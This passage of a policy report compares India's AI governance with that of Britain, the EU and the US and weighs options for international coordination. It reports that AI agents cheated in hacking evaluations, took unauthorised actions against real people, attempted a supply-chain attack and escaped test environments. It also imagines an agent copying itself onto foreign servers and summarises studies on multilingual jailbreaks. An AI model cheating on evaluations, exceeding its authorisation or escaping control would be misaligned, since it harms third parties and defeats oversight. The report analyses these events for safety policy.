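The US position limited what India could obtain. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told the summit that his government totally rejected "global governance of AI". According to Nolan, he urged other countries to build their own AI capabilities on American technology. He presented this as a form of sovereignty. Modi also argued for sovereignty, but his government meant Indian data, chips and models, while Kratsios meant owning and using the best technology available, which he said was American.

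The United States nevertheless endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, after refusing to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. Brookings took this as a sign that the US might accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules or new international bodies. The Declaration's repeated use of "voluntary" and "non-binding", and its respect for national sovereignty, presumably made it easier for the US to endorse.

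India could have kept the Seoul declaration's language by accepting a text without the United States, as France did in Paris. But a declaration on frontier AI means less without the country that has most of the leading developers. India also wanted American investment and joined the American-led Pax Silica during the summit. Getting both the United States and China to sign was an achievement, though it was easier because the text imposed no obligations on them.

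American opposition is a poor explanation for what the company commitments left out, because Kratsios objected to global governance, not to companies testing their own models. The American firms had already made voluntary safety promises at Seoul, and India could have asked them to report in New Delhi on their progress without creating a new international body. Instead, it asked for data on AI use and better tests in more languages. The commitments are therefore better evidence of India's own priorities than the Declaration, whose wording needed the agreement of dozens of governments.

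## How do Indian priorities differ from Western safety framings?

Britain, the European Union (EU) and the United States view AI safety differently. The British government tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, mostly with the developers' consent. The EU has a law that covers both everyday uses of AI and the largest models. The US government opposes broad regulation but tests some models and restricts who can use them.

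Like Britain, India leaves most uses of AI to existing regulators. It shares the EU's concern about discrimination and the American emphasis on growth. Unlike all three, it has no public body equipped to test frontier models, and its officials treat a lack of access to AI as a danger in itself.

### Britain: testing for dangerous abilities

British government researchers have tested frontier models since November 2023 in areas that the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes as critical to national security and public safety. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people.

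In one kind of test, staff at the AI Security Institute put a model in a simulated computer network and see how much of a multi-step attack it can complete. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of these simulations, according to the institute. The institute also studies whether models sabotage safety research or help with fraud. In July it reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

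Testing can also cause harm. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install).

Britain has had little legislation to support this work. The government's legislative programme of May 2026 contained no AI bill, as Jones noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026). In October ministers said they would consider using a cybersecurity bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including systems that evade human oversight, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They soon proposed a clause that would let the government inspect and test AI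 companies anywhere in the world, Smith reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still found gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a statutory right to examine models and of a "power to stop". It also calls for clearer definitions of harm and acceptable risk.

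British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has made loss of control a central concern. On 30 November he said that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The AI Security Institute had found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

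Britain's approach to ordinary uses of AI is close to India's, because existing regulators apply general principles such as fairness and transparency in their own sectors. An annex to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* describes Britain's approach but leaves out the AI Security Institute. The annex gives each country only a line or two, so the omission is weak evidence of what the drafters thought of the institute.

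### The European Union: rules for uses and for models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts uses of AI by risk:

- It bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring and most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
- High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and many policing tasks. Developers must manage the risks, use suitable data, keep logs and allow for human oversight.
- Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and must label deepfakes.
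- Most other uses face few new duties.

Telangana's ration-card software would probably count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, because that category includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. The developer would have to show that the data was good enough for the purpose, and the welfare department would have to assess the effect on people's rights before using the system. These steps might not have stopped the software from confusing two men with similar names, but officials would have had a duty to look for such errors before anyone lost their rations. However, the high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

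The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers must document their models, with some exceptions for open ones, and publish a summary of the training data. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations (ten trillion trillion). Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

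A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers one way to comply with the EU's AI law. Developers who follow it must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The same law therefore covers both biased welfare software and loss of control over frontier models, which weakens any claim that a government has to choose between addressing present and future harms.

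### The United States: fewer rules, more security checks

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The scheme is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The order's other main subjects were cybersecurity and the prosecution of cybercrime (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its newest models, so at least some American controls were mandatory.

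The White House finished a framework for testing AI models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. It was unclear which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Whether developers can share them matters more for India, because any testing institute it set up would need access to the models.

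Some American states go further than the federal government. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents.

### Comparing the lists of risks

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts eight risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including India, China, Brazil and Kenya, nominated experts to advise on the report, so it isn't simply a Western document. India's nominee for the first edition, in January 2025, was Balaraman Ravindran, who later chaired the committee that wrote India's 2025 Guidelines. The committee therefore knew about the risks on the international list, including those it left off its own.

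| 2025 Guidelines | International AI Safety Report 2026 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious uses | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation | Match on deepfakes and deception; the Guidelines add attacks on AI systems |
| Bias and discrimination | No category | India only |
| Transparency failures, including use of personal data without consent | No category | India only |
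| Systemic risks: disruption of AI supply | Systemic risks: effects of widespread use on jobs and autonomy | Same name, different risks |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | Both name it, but treat it differently |
| National security | Cyberattacks; influence and manipulation | Match on cyberattacks and disinformation; only India lists autonomous weapons |
| No category | Biological and chemical risks | Safety Report only |
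| No category; the safety sutra asks for robust systems | Reliability challenges | Both discuss it, but only the Safety Report lists it as a risk |
| No category | Labour market impacts | Safety Report only |
| No category; a passage on children and recommendation engines | Risks to human autonomy | Partial match |

The two "India only" rows are weaker evidence of a disagreement than they look, because the 2025 edition of the Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly because a United Nations panel was examining the wider effects. The lack of an Indian category for biological and chemical risks is stronger evidence, since the Guidelines set out to list the main risks of AI in general.

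The term "systemic risk" could cause confusion in a negotiation. In the Guidelines it mostly means an interruption in the supply of AI, in the Safety Report it means the effects of widespread use, and in the EU's law it means large-scale harm from the most capable models. Indian and European officials could agree to reduce systemic risk while the Indians were thinking of chip exports and the Europeans of pathogens.

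Indian and Western framings also differ in the scale of the loss of control they describe. The Guidelines discuss trading-software failures, which people can normally reverse, whereas Bengio and colleagues mean scenarios "with no clear path to regaining control". The Safety Report judged that existing systems were not capable of causing such scenarios, but its evidence ended in December 2025. AI agents have since broken out of test environments. As far as is publicly known, their developers regained control, so these incidents resemble the start of such a scenario more than a complete one.

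### Harm, sufferer, cause and remedy

The next table summarises the main emphasis of each government. All four have other policies that don't fit neatly into it.

| | India | Britain | EU | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the harm? | Deepfakes, bias and cyberattacks; missing out on AI | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, loss of control | Violations of rights and safety; large-scale harm from the biggest models | Cyberattacks and other security threats; losing the lead in AI |
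| Who suffers? | Internet users, women, children and marginalised groups; countries without computing power | The public and essential services | People subject to automated decisions; the wider public | The nation, its infrastructure and its companies |
| Who or what causes it? | People who misuse AI, careless platforms and users of AI; a few dominant firms | Attackers, and models that act against instructions | Companies that build or use risky systems | Criminals and foreign rivals; excessive regulation |
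| What is the remedy? | Platform rules, existing laws, voluntary measures and public investment | Government testing, with legal powers under discussion | Binding duties that increase with risk | Voluntary tests before release, and limits on access |

A short official statement can show what a government puts first. When the Press Information Bureau summarised the Indian Guidelines in December 2025, it gave bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as examples of risk. The summary didn't mention loss of control or national security, although the Guidelines list both. Burnham's statement in November 2026 led with human control. Timing explains part of this contrast, because the Indian summary appeared before the release of Mythos and the escapes of 2026. India's planned AI law may change the comparison.

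### Does India's stage of development explain the difference?

A country where many people lack good doctors and teachers has more to gain from cheap AI. The Guidelines make economic growth, inclusive development, resilience and competitiveness the primary goal "at this stage". They also present access as a safety measure, because Indian developers need computing power to test whether their safeguards work for a very large population. In his foreword to the Safety Report, Vaishnaw, the IT minister, similarly ties AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and "institutional readiness". The report says that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 per cent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

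But a country's level of development doesn't determine how strictly it regulates AI. According to the Guidelines' annex, Brazil was considering a law that would sort AI systems by risk and impose duties on companies, while Japan and Singapore, which are much richer, relied mainly on voluntary measures. The United States is also rich and puts growth first.

Poverty also doesn't explain the missing category for biological weapons. A pandemic would do especially severe harm in a country with crowded cities and weak public hospitals, as India experienced in 2021. Concern for development better explains why Indian officials worry about slow adoption than why they leave out certain dangers.

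### Does it matter that the leading models come from abroad?

Most of the AI harm that Indian officials see comes from how models are used, often by people and companies in India, while the developers are often abroad. This explains the design of MeitY's rules well, and it fits India's response to Mythos in April 2026, when the finance minister could summon the heads of Indian banks but could only ask Anthropic for information.

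The EU regulates the largest models even though it has few leading developers of its own. Its law applies to any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever the company trained it. India could use its market the same way, though companies might delay products there, and a poorer country may have more to lose from a delay.

India's lack of frontier AI developers makes testing harder to arrange, but its small safety budget was a choice. The five-year budget for its safety pillar is worth about £2 million in total. Britain has an important laboratory in Google DeepMind, but many of the models its government tests are American, and it chose to pay for the expertise. In February 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute announced grants to 60 projects on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from a fund that had reached £27 million with help from partners.

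### The memory of the nuclear treaty

Indian strategists distrust the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many fear a similar arrangement for advanced AI, in which countries with powerful models would keep them while others accepted limits in the name of safety.

India has a closer precedent in computing. In the 1980s the United States refused to sell India a powerful Cray supercomputer, partly out of concern that it might be used to design nuclear weapons, and offered a weaker one for weather forecasting. India responded by setting up a state centre that built its own machine, PARAM, by 1991. Indian officials also have more recent reasons to worry about exclusion. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on exports of AI chips that exempted 18 close allies but not India. The Trump administration withdrew the plan in May, before its main limits took effect. A year later,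 the United States issued the order that cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models.

This history helps explain why India asks at summits for computing power, open models and respect for sovereignty. It explains much less about domestic policy, since a fear of nuclear-style clubs has little to do with labelling deepfakes. It also can't explain why India endorsed the warnings about frontier models at Bletchley and Seoul.

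The direct evidence is also thin. The Guidelines mention nuclear energy as a technology with good and bad uses, but don't mention the treaty. India has also joined technology-control groups when it could enter on acceptable terms, including the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016 and the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods in 2017. This suggests that India objects more to being excluded from such groups than to the groups themselves.

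### Does India underrate rare disasters?

Because the Guidelines rely on "empirical evidence of harm", they can miss rare harms, even ones that matter more than common harms. Suppose AI creates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people. That is an average of 1,000 deaths a year. But there would be a 95 per cent chance of no such disaster in 50 years, so India's incident database would probably contain no record of one. A government that waited for that evidence would act only after a million people had died, if it acted at all.

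One reply is that nobody knows how likely a disaster is. A regulator could justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough one, and India has few officials to spare from dealing with the fraud and discrimination that are happening now. Bengio and colleagues call this difficulty the "evidence dilemma": acting early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting can leave people exposed. Indian officials could add that British and American testers already examine the leading models, so India can benefit from safer products without repeating the work.

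Uncertainty is a stronger argument against burdensome measures, such as licensing every model, than against simple ones, such as asking a developer for test results it already has. Relying on foreign testers is risky if they keep their findings secret or test only for threats to their own countries. India can also prepare for disasters without controlling foreign laboratories. It could improve its monitoring of infectious disease, protect its power grid and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. These measures would be useful even if the danger did not come from AI.

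The disagreement over frontier risk is within the Indian government as well as between India and the West, since some Indian officials also want the issue to get more attention. In his foreword to the Safety Report, Vaishnaw draws attention to model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. He also calls the world's frameworks for managing risk "still immature". The Guidelines his ministry had released three months earlier contain no such thresholds. Shrivastava of the IndiaAI Mission has also called for guardrails.

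### Do Western governments neglect everyday harms?

Indian priorities differ most clearly from those of the United States and Britain. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 told the federal standards agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and inclusion from its guide to AI risk. Misinformation is the first example in India's first category of risk. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. If other countries copied those priorities, their institutes would not treat software's unfair rejection of a Dalit applicant as a safety problem.

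British officials can reply that a specialist institute shouldn't do everything. Data protection and equality regulators handle biased decisions, and the institute does work on some harms people already suffer, including fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. This division of labour is reasonable in a country with well-staffed regulators. But India's data protection duties were not due to apply until May 2027, and the country has no general law against discrimination by private employers. An Indian institute that copied Britain's narrow remit would leave more people unprotected.

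The charge that the EU neglects present harms is wrong, because EU law does more about biased welfare and hiring systems than anything in the Indian Guidelines. The Indian government is also poorly placed to make this charge, since it asks employers to address bias voluntarily and exempts many state activities from data protection.

The complaint about being excluded from the technology is fairer, because even the EU's law does little for countries that lack computing power. A safety agreement that protected Indians from a dangerous model but kept useful models from their hospitals and banks would still harm them. Western governments tend to treat that harm as a trade or aid issue, while Indian officials treat it as a safety issue, which makes sense when the model can find flaws in a bank's software.

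### Do safeguards work in Indian languages?

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but most of their examples are in a few major languages, so researchers have tested whether models also refuse such requests in other languages. In a 2023 study, Brown University researchers translated 520 harmful requests with Google Translate, gave them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back into English. The model gave harmful answers to about 1 per cent of the requests in English, 7 per cent in Hindi, 13 per cent in Bengali and 53 per cent in Zulu.

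*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2023) reports a similar pattern in tests of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in nine languages besides English. The models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in the languages with the least training data, which included Bengali, as in those with the most. Training ChatGPT on safety examples in several languages reduced the number of unsafe answers.

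These results are old, and developers have replaced both models. They show that safety training can fail to carry over between languages, but they don't measure how often today's models fail in Bengali. They may also understate the risk for smaller Indian languages. Hindi and Bengali each have hundreds of millions of speakers and a lot of text online, while Santali and Bodo have far fewer speakers and far less text. India's constitution lists 22 languages, and a developer who tests only Hindi will learn little about most of them.

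Western governments have also studied how AI safeguards work in different languages. In 2025 testers from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, Britain and several other countries, along with the EU, examined two freely available models in ten languages, including Telugu, which more than 80 million Indians speak. Singapore's AI safety institute led the work, and India did not take part. The testers wrote or translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime and privacy. They found that safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and that AI systems used to grade the answers did not always agree with human reviewers. A laboratory that translates its English tests and has another model mark the results therefore also needs people who speak the language.

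Indian researchers could supply that expertise, and their work would serve both Indian and Western priorities. A Telugu speaker who asks a chatbot for medical advice should get the same protection as someone who asks in English. Weak safeguards in Telugu also matter to foreign governments, because a criminal in London or California can exploit them using translation software.

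## What does India's position mean for coordination on advanced AI?

India takes part in the United Nations' work on AI and belongs to the American-led supply-chain group Pax Silica. But it is not part of the network of government institutes that test advanced models, or of the channel through which the United States and China plan to discuss AI accidents. It can therefore influence broad principles more easily than technical methods or emergency arrangements.

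### The network of testing institutes

Governments that test AI compare their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the founders were building on a statement about safety science that leaders, not including India's, had agreed in Seoul that May. The network changed its name in late 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

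UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, written shortly before the New Delhi summit, lists the ten members of an international network on AI evaluation: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. India isn't among them, even though the network planned to meet at the summit. India also took no part in the 2025 tests of models in ten languages, including Telugu, an Indian language.

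Kenya's membership shows that a country can join the network without being rich or having a frontier developer. India's obstacle may be that it lacks a formal safety institute. The network's founding members were safety institutes and offices with a government mandate, and as late as October 2026 India had not formally established its own.

### The United Nations

In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve from February 2026 to February 2029, according to IISD, a sustainable development research institute. One of them is Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras (UN India, *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*). He chaired the committee that wrote India's 2025 Guidelines, so he can explain Indian conditions to the other experts. But he can't commit the government to anything,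 because members serve in a personal capacity (Guterres, *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*).

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Kirti Vardhan Singh, India's junior foreign minister, said there that AI governance should preserve human oversight, uphold human rights and prevent misuse, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). He added that developing countries must close "glaring capacity gaps" before they can take part meaningfully. His reported remarks don't make clear whether he meant this as a request for help or a reason to delay rules.

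Singh also said the Dialogue had to take place at the UN and called it "a deciding forum", although it has no power to bind states. Yet India's own summit text, the New Delhi Declaration, had mentioned neither the panel nor the Dialogue five months earlier. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) calls the omission "particularly striking". India may have left them out to secure the endorsement of the United States, which rejects global governance of AI, but this is a guess.

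### The G20 and BRICS

India has used the G20, a group of large economies, mainly to discuss growth. When it hosted the leaders in 2023, they agreed on a "pro-innovation" approach to AI that would take account of the risks. In September 2026, around the time of a G20 innovation meeting, Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, discussed AI, chips and data centres with the American commerce secretary. Free Press Journal's *India Joins US & 24 Nations In Global 6G Initiative* (2026) reports that the talks led to cooperation on mobile networks, but doesn't mention frontier safety.

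BRICS, whose members include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, is more awkward for India. Its leaders agreed in 2025 that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance, which suits India well. But China has since set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai, which by July 2026 had 29 participating countries, including many BRICS members but not India. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article, suggests that India may have stayed out because of security concerns and its other alignments. It warns that India could become isolated just as it was preparing to host the BRICS summit.

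### Pax Silica

India signed the Pax Silica declaration on the last day of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, two months after the founding members. The declaration mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors once, according to *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026), though many Indian commentators treated it as an agreement about chips. Bhandari sees the group as a way to spread American technology and contain China's. It had grown to 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan by the time Bean wrote *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean supports the initiative but found few tangible results and reports criticism that it is non-binding and unfocused.

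The group's statements treat regulation mostly as something that could hold AI back. India was one of 35 signatories of a joint statement on 25 June (Deccan Chronicle, *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains*, 2026). Its text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, says the governments aim to "champion a pro-growth regulatory environment". Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (Prokerala, *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership*, 2026). India had gone further that February in a bilateral statement with the United States, in which the two governments said that a significant risk to the free world was "not the advancement of AI, but the failure to lead it" (quoted in Kerala Kaumudi).

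A smaller group of ten signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, including India, the United States, Britain, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. They promised working groups on five subjects, one of them "AI security and resilience", according to Prokerala's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026). India could use that working group to discuss dangerous models with the American and British governments. So far, though, the signatories' stated worries are the theft of sensitive technology and attacks on ports, power systems and networks, not models that resist their operators.

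Membership in Pax Silica, which India had joined almost four months earlier, also gave it no protection when the United States cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models on 12 June. In March, Bhandari had urged Washington to assure its partners that it would not arbitrarily withdraw technology they had adopted. On 25 June, India signed a statement that supported wider access to computing power but contained no such assurance.

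### India's response to the US–China talks

When Chinese president Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents, and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, Business Standard reported. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

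Two Indian officials responded differently in October. On October 7, Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, said it was "very important" for India and other countries to join the consultations that lead to regulation, and described India as one of the leaders of the Global South. On October 23, Vaishnaw, the IT minister, urged the countries with the world's top three or four AI ecosystems to establish shared principles for evaluating the technology, according to EconoTimes.

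Shrivastava asked for a broad group and Vaishnaw for a small one, but both proposals could give India a seat. In late 2025 a Stanford University ranking put India third for AI, behind the United States and China, so Vaishnaw was probably counting India among the top few. However, the ranking covers research, talent and the economy, and does not show that India can build a frontier model.

The two ideas conflict for everyone else. Kenya already belongs to the network of testing institutes but would have no part in a group of four. As a compromise, a few technically advanced countries could draft the testing methods, and a larger group could decide what rules to base on them. But the choice of methods affects what regulators later find. If the methods covered cyberattacks but not failures in Swahili, Kenya would enter the debate over rules with no data on its own problem. India would find this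 arrangement hard to defend because it has made a similar complaint about its own exclusion.

Both remarks are limited evidence of how India would negotiate. Shrivastava was speaking at a trade event and Vaishnaw at a media company's conference, and neither presented a negotiating position that the Cabinet had agreed to.

### What India can bargain with

India's market is its most immediate source of influence. Anthropic said in February 2026 that India had become its second-largest market, Nolan reported. The company also opened an office in Bengaluru. A company in that position will usually answer a ministry's questions. But restricting a leading model would hurt India's own businesses, including banks that might need the model to find flaws in their software. A threat to restrict a model is therefore most believable when the developer can easily comply. To keep its Indian customers, a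 developer would probably agree to warn CERT-In about accidents or to publish its safety results in Hindi, but it would not stop training its next model.

India is also becoming an important place to build data centres. Vaishnaw expected more than 200 billion dollars of investment in AI and related technology within two years. The largest pledges cover much longer periods, with Reliance promising 110 billion dollars over seven years and Adani 100 billion by 2035. Among foreign companies, Microsoft had committed 17.5 billion dollars, and OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of a data-centre business owned by TCS, India's largest software exporter.

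Once these buildings are in use, the government will have something physical to inspect and regulate. Until then it is competing with other countries to attract them, which makes it reluctant to impose conditions.

India's processing power depends on Nvidia and Google chips, which is a weakness. Bhandari rates the country as modest at nearly every layer of AI hardware, and Nolan puts the American and Chinese share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at about 90 per cent. Indian firms do rank among the top ten suppliers of some data-centre equipment, such as backup power systems, but a data centre can replace a supplier of backup power much more easily than a supplier of advanced chips.

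Indian engineers give the country expertise more than bargaining power. Many work for foreign companies, and the government can't withdraw their labour to gain concessions in negotiations. They could contribute most to work that others find difficult, such as testing models in India's languages.

Brookings praises India's strategy as an example of "managed interdependence", in which a country identifies what it depends on, finds several suppliers and concentrates on what it can do well. The strategy should make India harder to coerce, but it doesn't give India a veto over what others do.

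India's standing in the Global South is harder to measure. About 90 countries endorsed its summit declaration, and India is one of ten pilot countries in an AI programme run with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency (Prokerala's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026)). India can help make an agreement acceptable to governments that distrust the United States and China. But developing countries have not appointed India to speak for them, and those in China's new organisation can also raise their concerns there.

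### Five possible agreements

India has not published a position on most of the agreements governments might negotiate about advanced AI. The middle column of the table gives India's record, and every judgement in the right-hand column is an inference.

| Possible agreement | What India has said or done | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Requires companies to report cyber incidents within six hours; plans an AI incident database | Accept, if India also receives warnings |
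| Shared evaluation methods | Vaishnaw called for common principles; the summit produced promises of multilingual testing | Accept voluntary methods; ask to help write them |
| Content provenance standards | Already requires labels and metadata | Accept readily; ask for strong duties on platforms |
| Limits on access to dangerous models | Signed a declaration against illicit transfers of technology; its companies sought access to Mythos | Accept limits on criminals; resist limits on Indians |
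| Pauses or licensing of training | Withdrew its own permission rule in 2024; signed statements favouring light regulation | Resist |

### Incident reporting

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a laboratory in California and copies itself onto rented servers in Hyderabad. If the US–China channel is the only international arrangement, American officials will know whom to call in Beijing, but Indian officials might not find out until the server company notices the agent and reports it to CERT-In. By then the agent could have moved elsewhere. India would gain a lot from a wider system and lose little by joining.

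India already shares some information of this kind. In September 2025 it joined HealthAI's network of health regulators, which exchange good practice and information about medical AI (HealthAI, 2025). This is only a partial precedent, because a hospital's faulty diagnostic tool rarely needs a response within hours.

Governments would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. The 2025 Guidelines take a broad view of harm that includes deepfakes and biased decisions. If one reporting channel carried every Indian deepfake complaint, the rare report of an escaped AI agent would be hard to spot. Negotiators could solve this with an urgent channel for dangerous failures and a slower database for everything else. India would probably insist that the database also get proper attention.

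India would presumably resist a duty to publish everything, since its own planned database would be confidential and partly classified. Its emphasis on national control in weapons talks suggests it would also want to leave out military systems.

### Shared evaluation methods

The testing network has already agreed on several principles that India could easily accept. Its members think that testers should decide in advance what they want to find out, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, and report how uncertain the results are. They also agree that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, which is very close to what India asked of AI companies at its summit.

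An Indian laboratory might want to know whether a chatbot will explain in Telugu how to make a bomb. Under the network's principles, its researchers would first decide whether to test what an ordinary user would see or what a determined expert could extract. They would then read a sample of the conversations themselves, because an automated grader might mark a confused Telugu answer as a refusal when a Telugu speaker could see that it contained most of the instructions.

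Network members have not decided how much to publish. Full details of a test for dangerous abilities would help other researchers check it, but could also help an attacker. If members keep sensitive methods among themselves, India will know less than a member such as Kenya about the models Indian citizens use, which gives India a practical reason to finish setting up its institute. India might also work through Japan, a member with which it has agreed to cooperate on AI, though the *Japan–India Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of artificial intelligence*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, emphasises resilience, competitiveness and innovation.

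India would probably ask for access to unreleased models and for help with the cost of testing. It would be more reluctant if other countries started using the tests to decide which products could enter their markets, since small Indian developers might struggle to pay for testing. Indian officials have not discussed that possibility in public, but this reluctance follows from their opposition to heavy compliance burdens at home.

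### Content provenance standards

Content provenance is a record of a file's origin and edits. A camera or image generator attaches the record and signs it cryptographically, and a platform checks the signature before it shows viewers a label. An international standard matters because a foreign platform that can't read an Indian tool's record won't show the label, even if the tool attached the record correctly.

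This agreement is closest to what Indian ministers already want. Modi asked for authenticity labels at the New Delhi summit, and in October 2026 Vaishnaw called deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society" (The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026)).

The dispute would be over whom the record identifies. India's 2026 rules require an identifier for the tool that made a file, but in March 2024 MeitY briefly asked for metadata that could identify the first creator. The police could use such metadata to find a fraudster, or someone who had satirised a minister. If India revived that demand, European governments would probably object on privacy grounds. A standard that records only the tool and the edits has a much better chance of being agreed.

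A standard for labelling AI-generated video would do almost nothing about cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control, but governments could easily agree on it and count it as progress on advanced AI.

### Limits on access to dangerous models

Indian officials have not objected to such limits in principle. In July 2026 remarks reported by IANS, Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, discussed American restrictions on frontier models without complaining that Indians were among those shut out. India also made a political commitment in the San Francisco Declaration to protect sensitive technology, including software and technical knowledge, from theft and hostile governments.

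India would object much more strongly to limits based on nationality. The June order treated an Indian bank's security team like a criminal. India could reasonably ask for exceptions for CERT-In, banks and power companies, and for notice before they lose access, so that a team halfway through checking a payment system isn't left without its tools. In return, it might offer to vet users, record what they do and punish misuse.

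India belongs to several export-control groups, which suggests that it could accept such terms. The United States would have to decide how far to trust Indian institutions to keep a model secure, and a leak from one careless bank could end the arrangement for everyone.

Modi's argument for open code also makes coordination harder, because no government can limit access to a model that anyone can download. India would probably support restrictions on a few models with proven hacking ability, as long as the restrictions didn't become a general rule against open models, which many Indian developers and universities rely on.

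### Pauses and licensing

India's record suggests it would resist both a licensing agreement and a mandatory pause. Licensing would require developers to get permission before training a model above a certain size or ability. In a pause, governments would order developers to stop until they had met some condition, such as passing safety tests. The Guidelines discourage licences unless they are "necessary", MeitY abandoned its own permission rule within two weeks, and India has signed several statements with the United States in favour of lighter regulation. The New Delhi Declaration emphasises voluntary measures led by industry. MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, found this wording in line with the Trump administration's approach.

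Yet India's interests are less clear than its statements. A threshold set at today's leading models would probably not affect any Indian developer for years. A pause at the frontier would give Indian companies time to catch up and banks time to repair their software. If the danger is real, India would also avoid a disaster with very little harm to its own industry.

The main objection is that the limit would freeze the existing order, as Indian strategists say of the nuclear treaty. A future Indian laboratory could reach the limit just as it became competitive. India would therefore probably ask for an end date, a say in when the limits applied, and access to existing models for hospitals and other public services. Those terms might not satisfy officials who dislike licensing on principle, but India's response to them would help show whether it objected to the restriction itself or to its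 own position under it.

India's position may also change when MeitY publishes its delayed consultation paper, though what Vaishnaw has outlined so far concerns how people use AI more than how companies train it.

### Would an agreement among the developers be enough?

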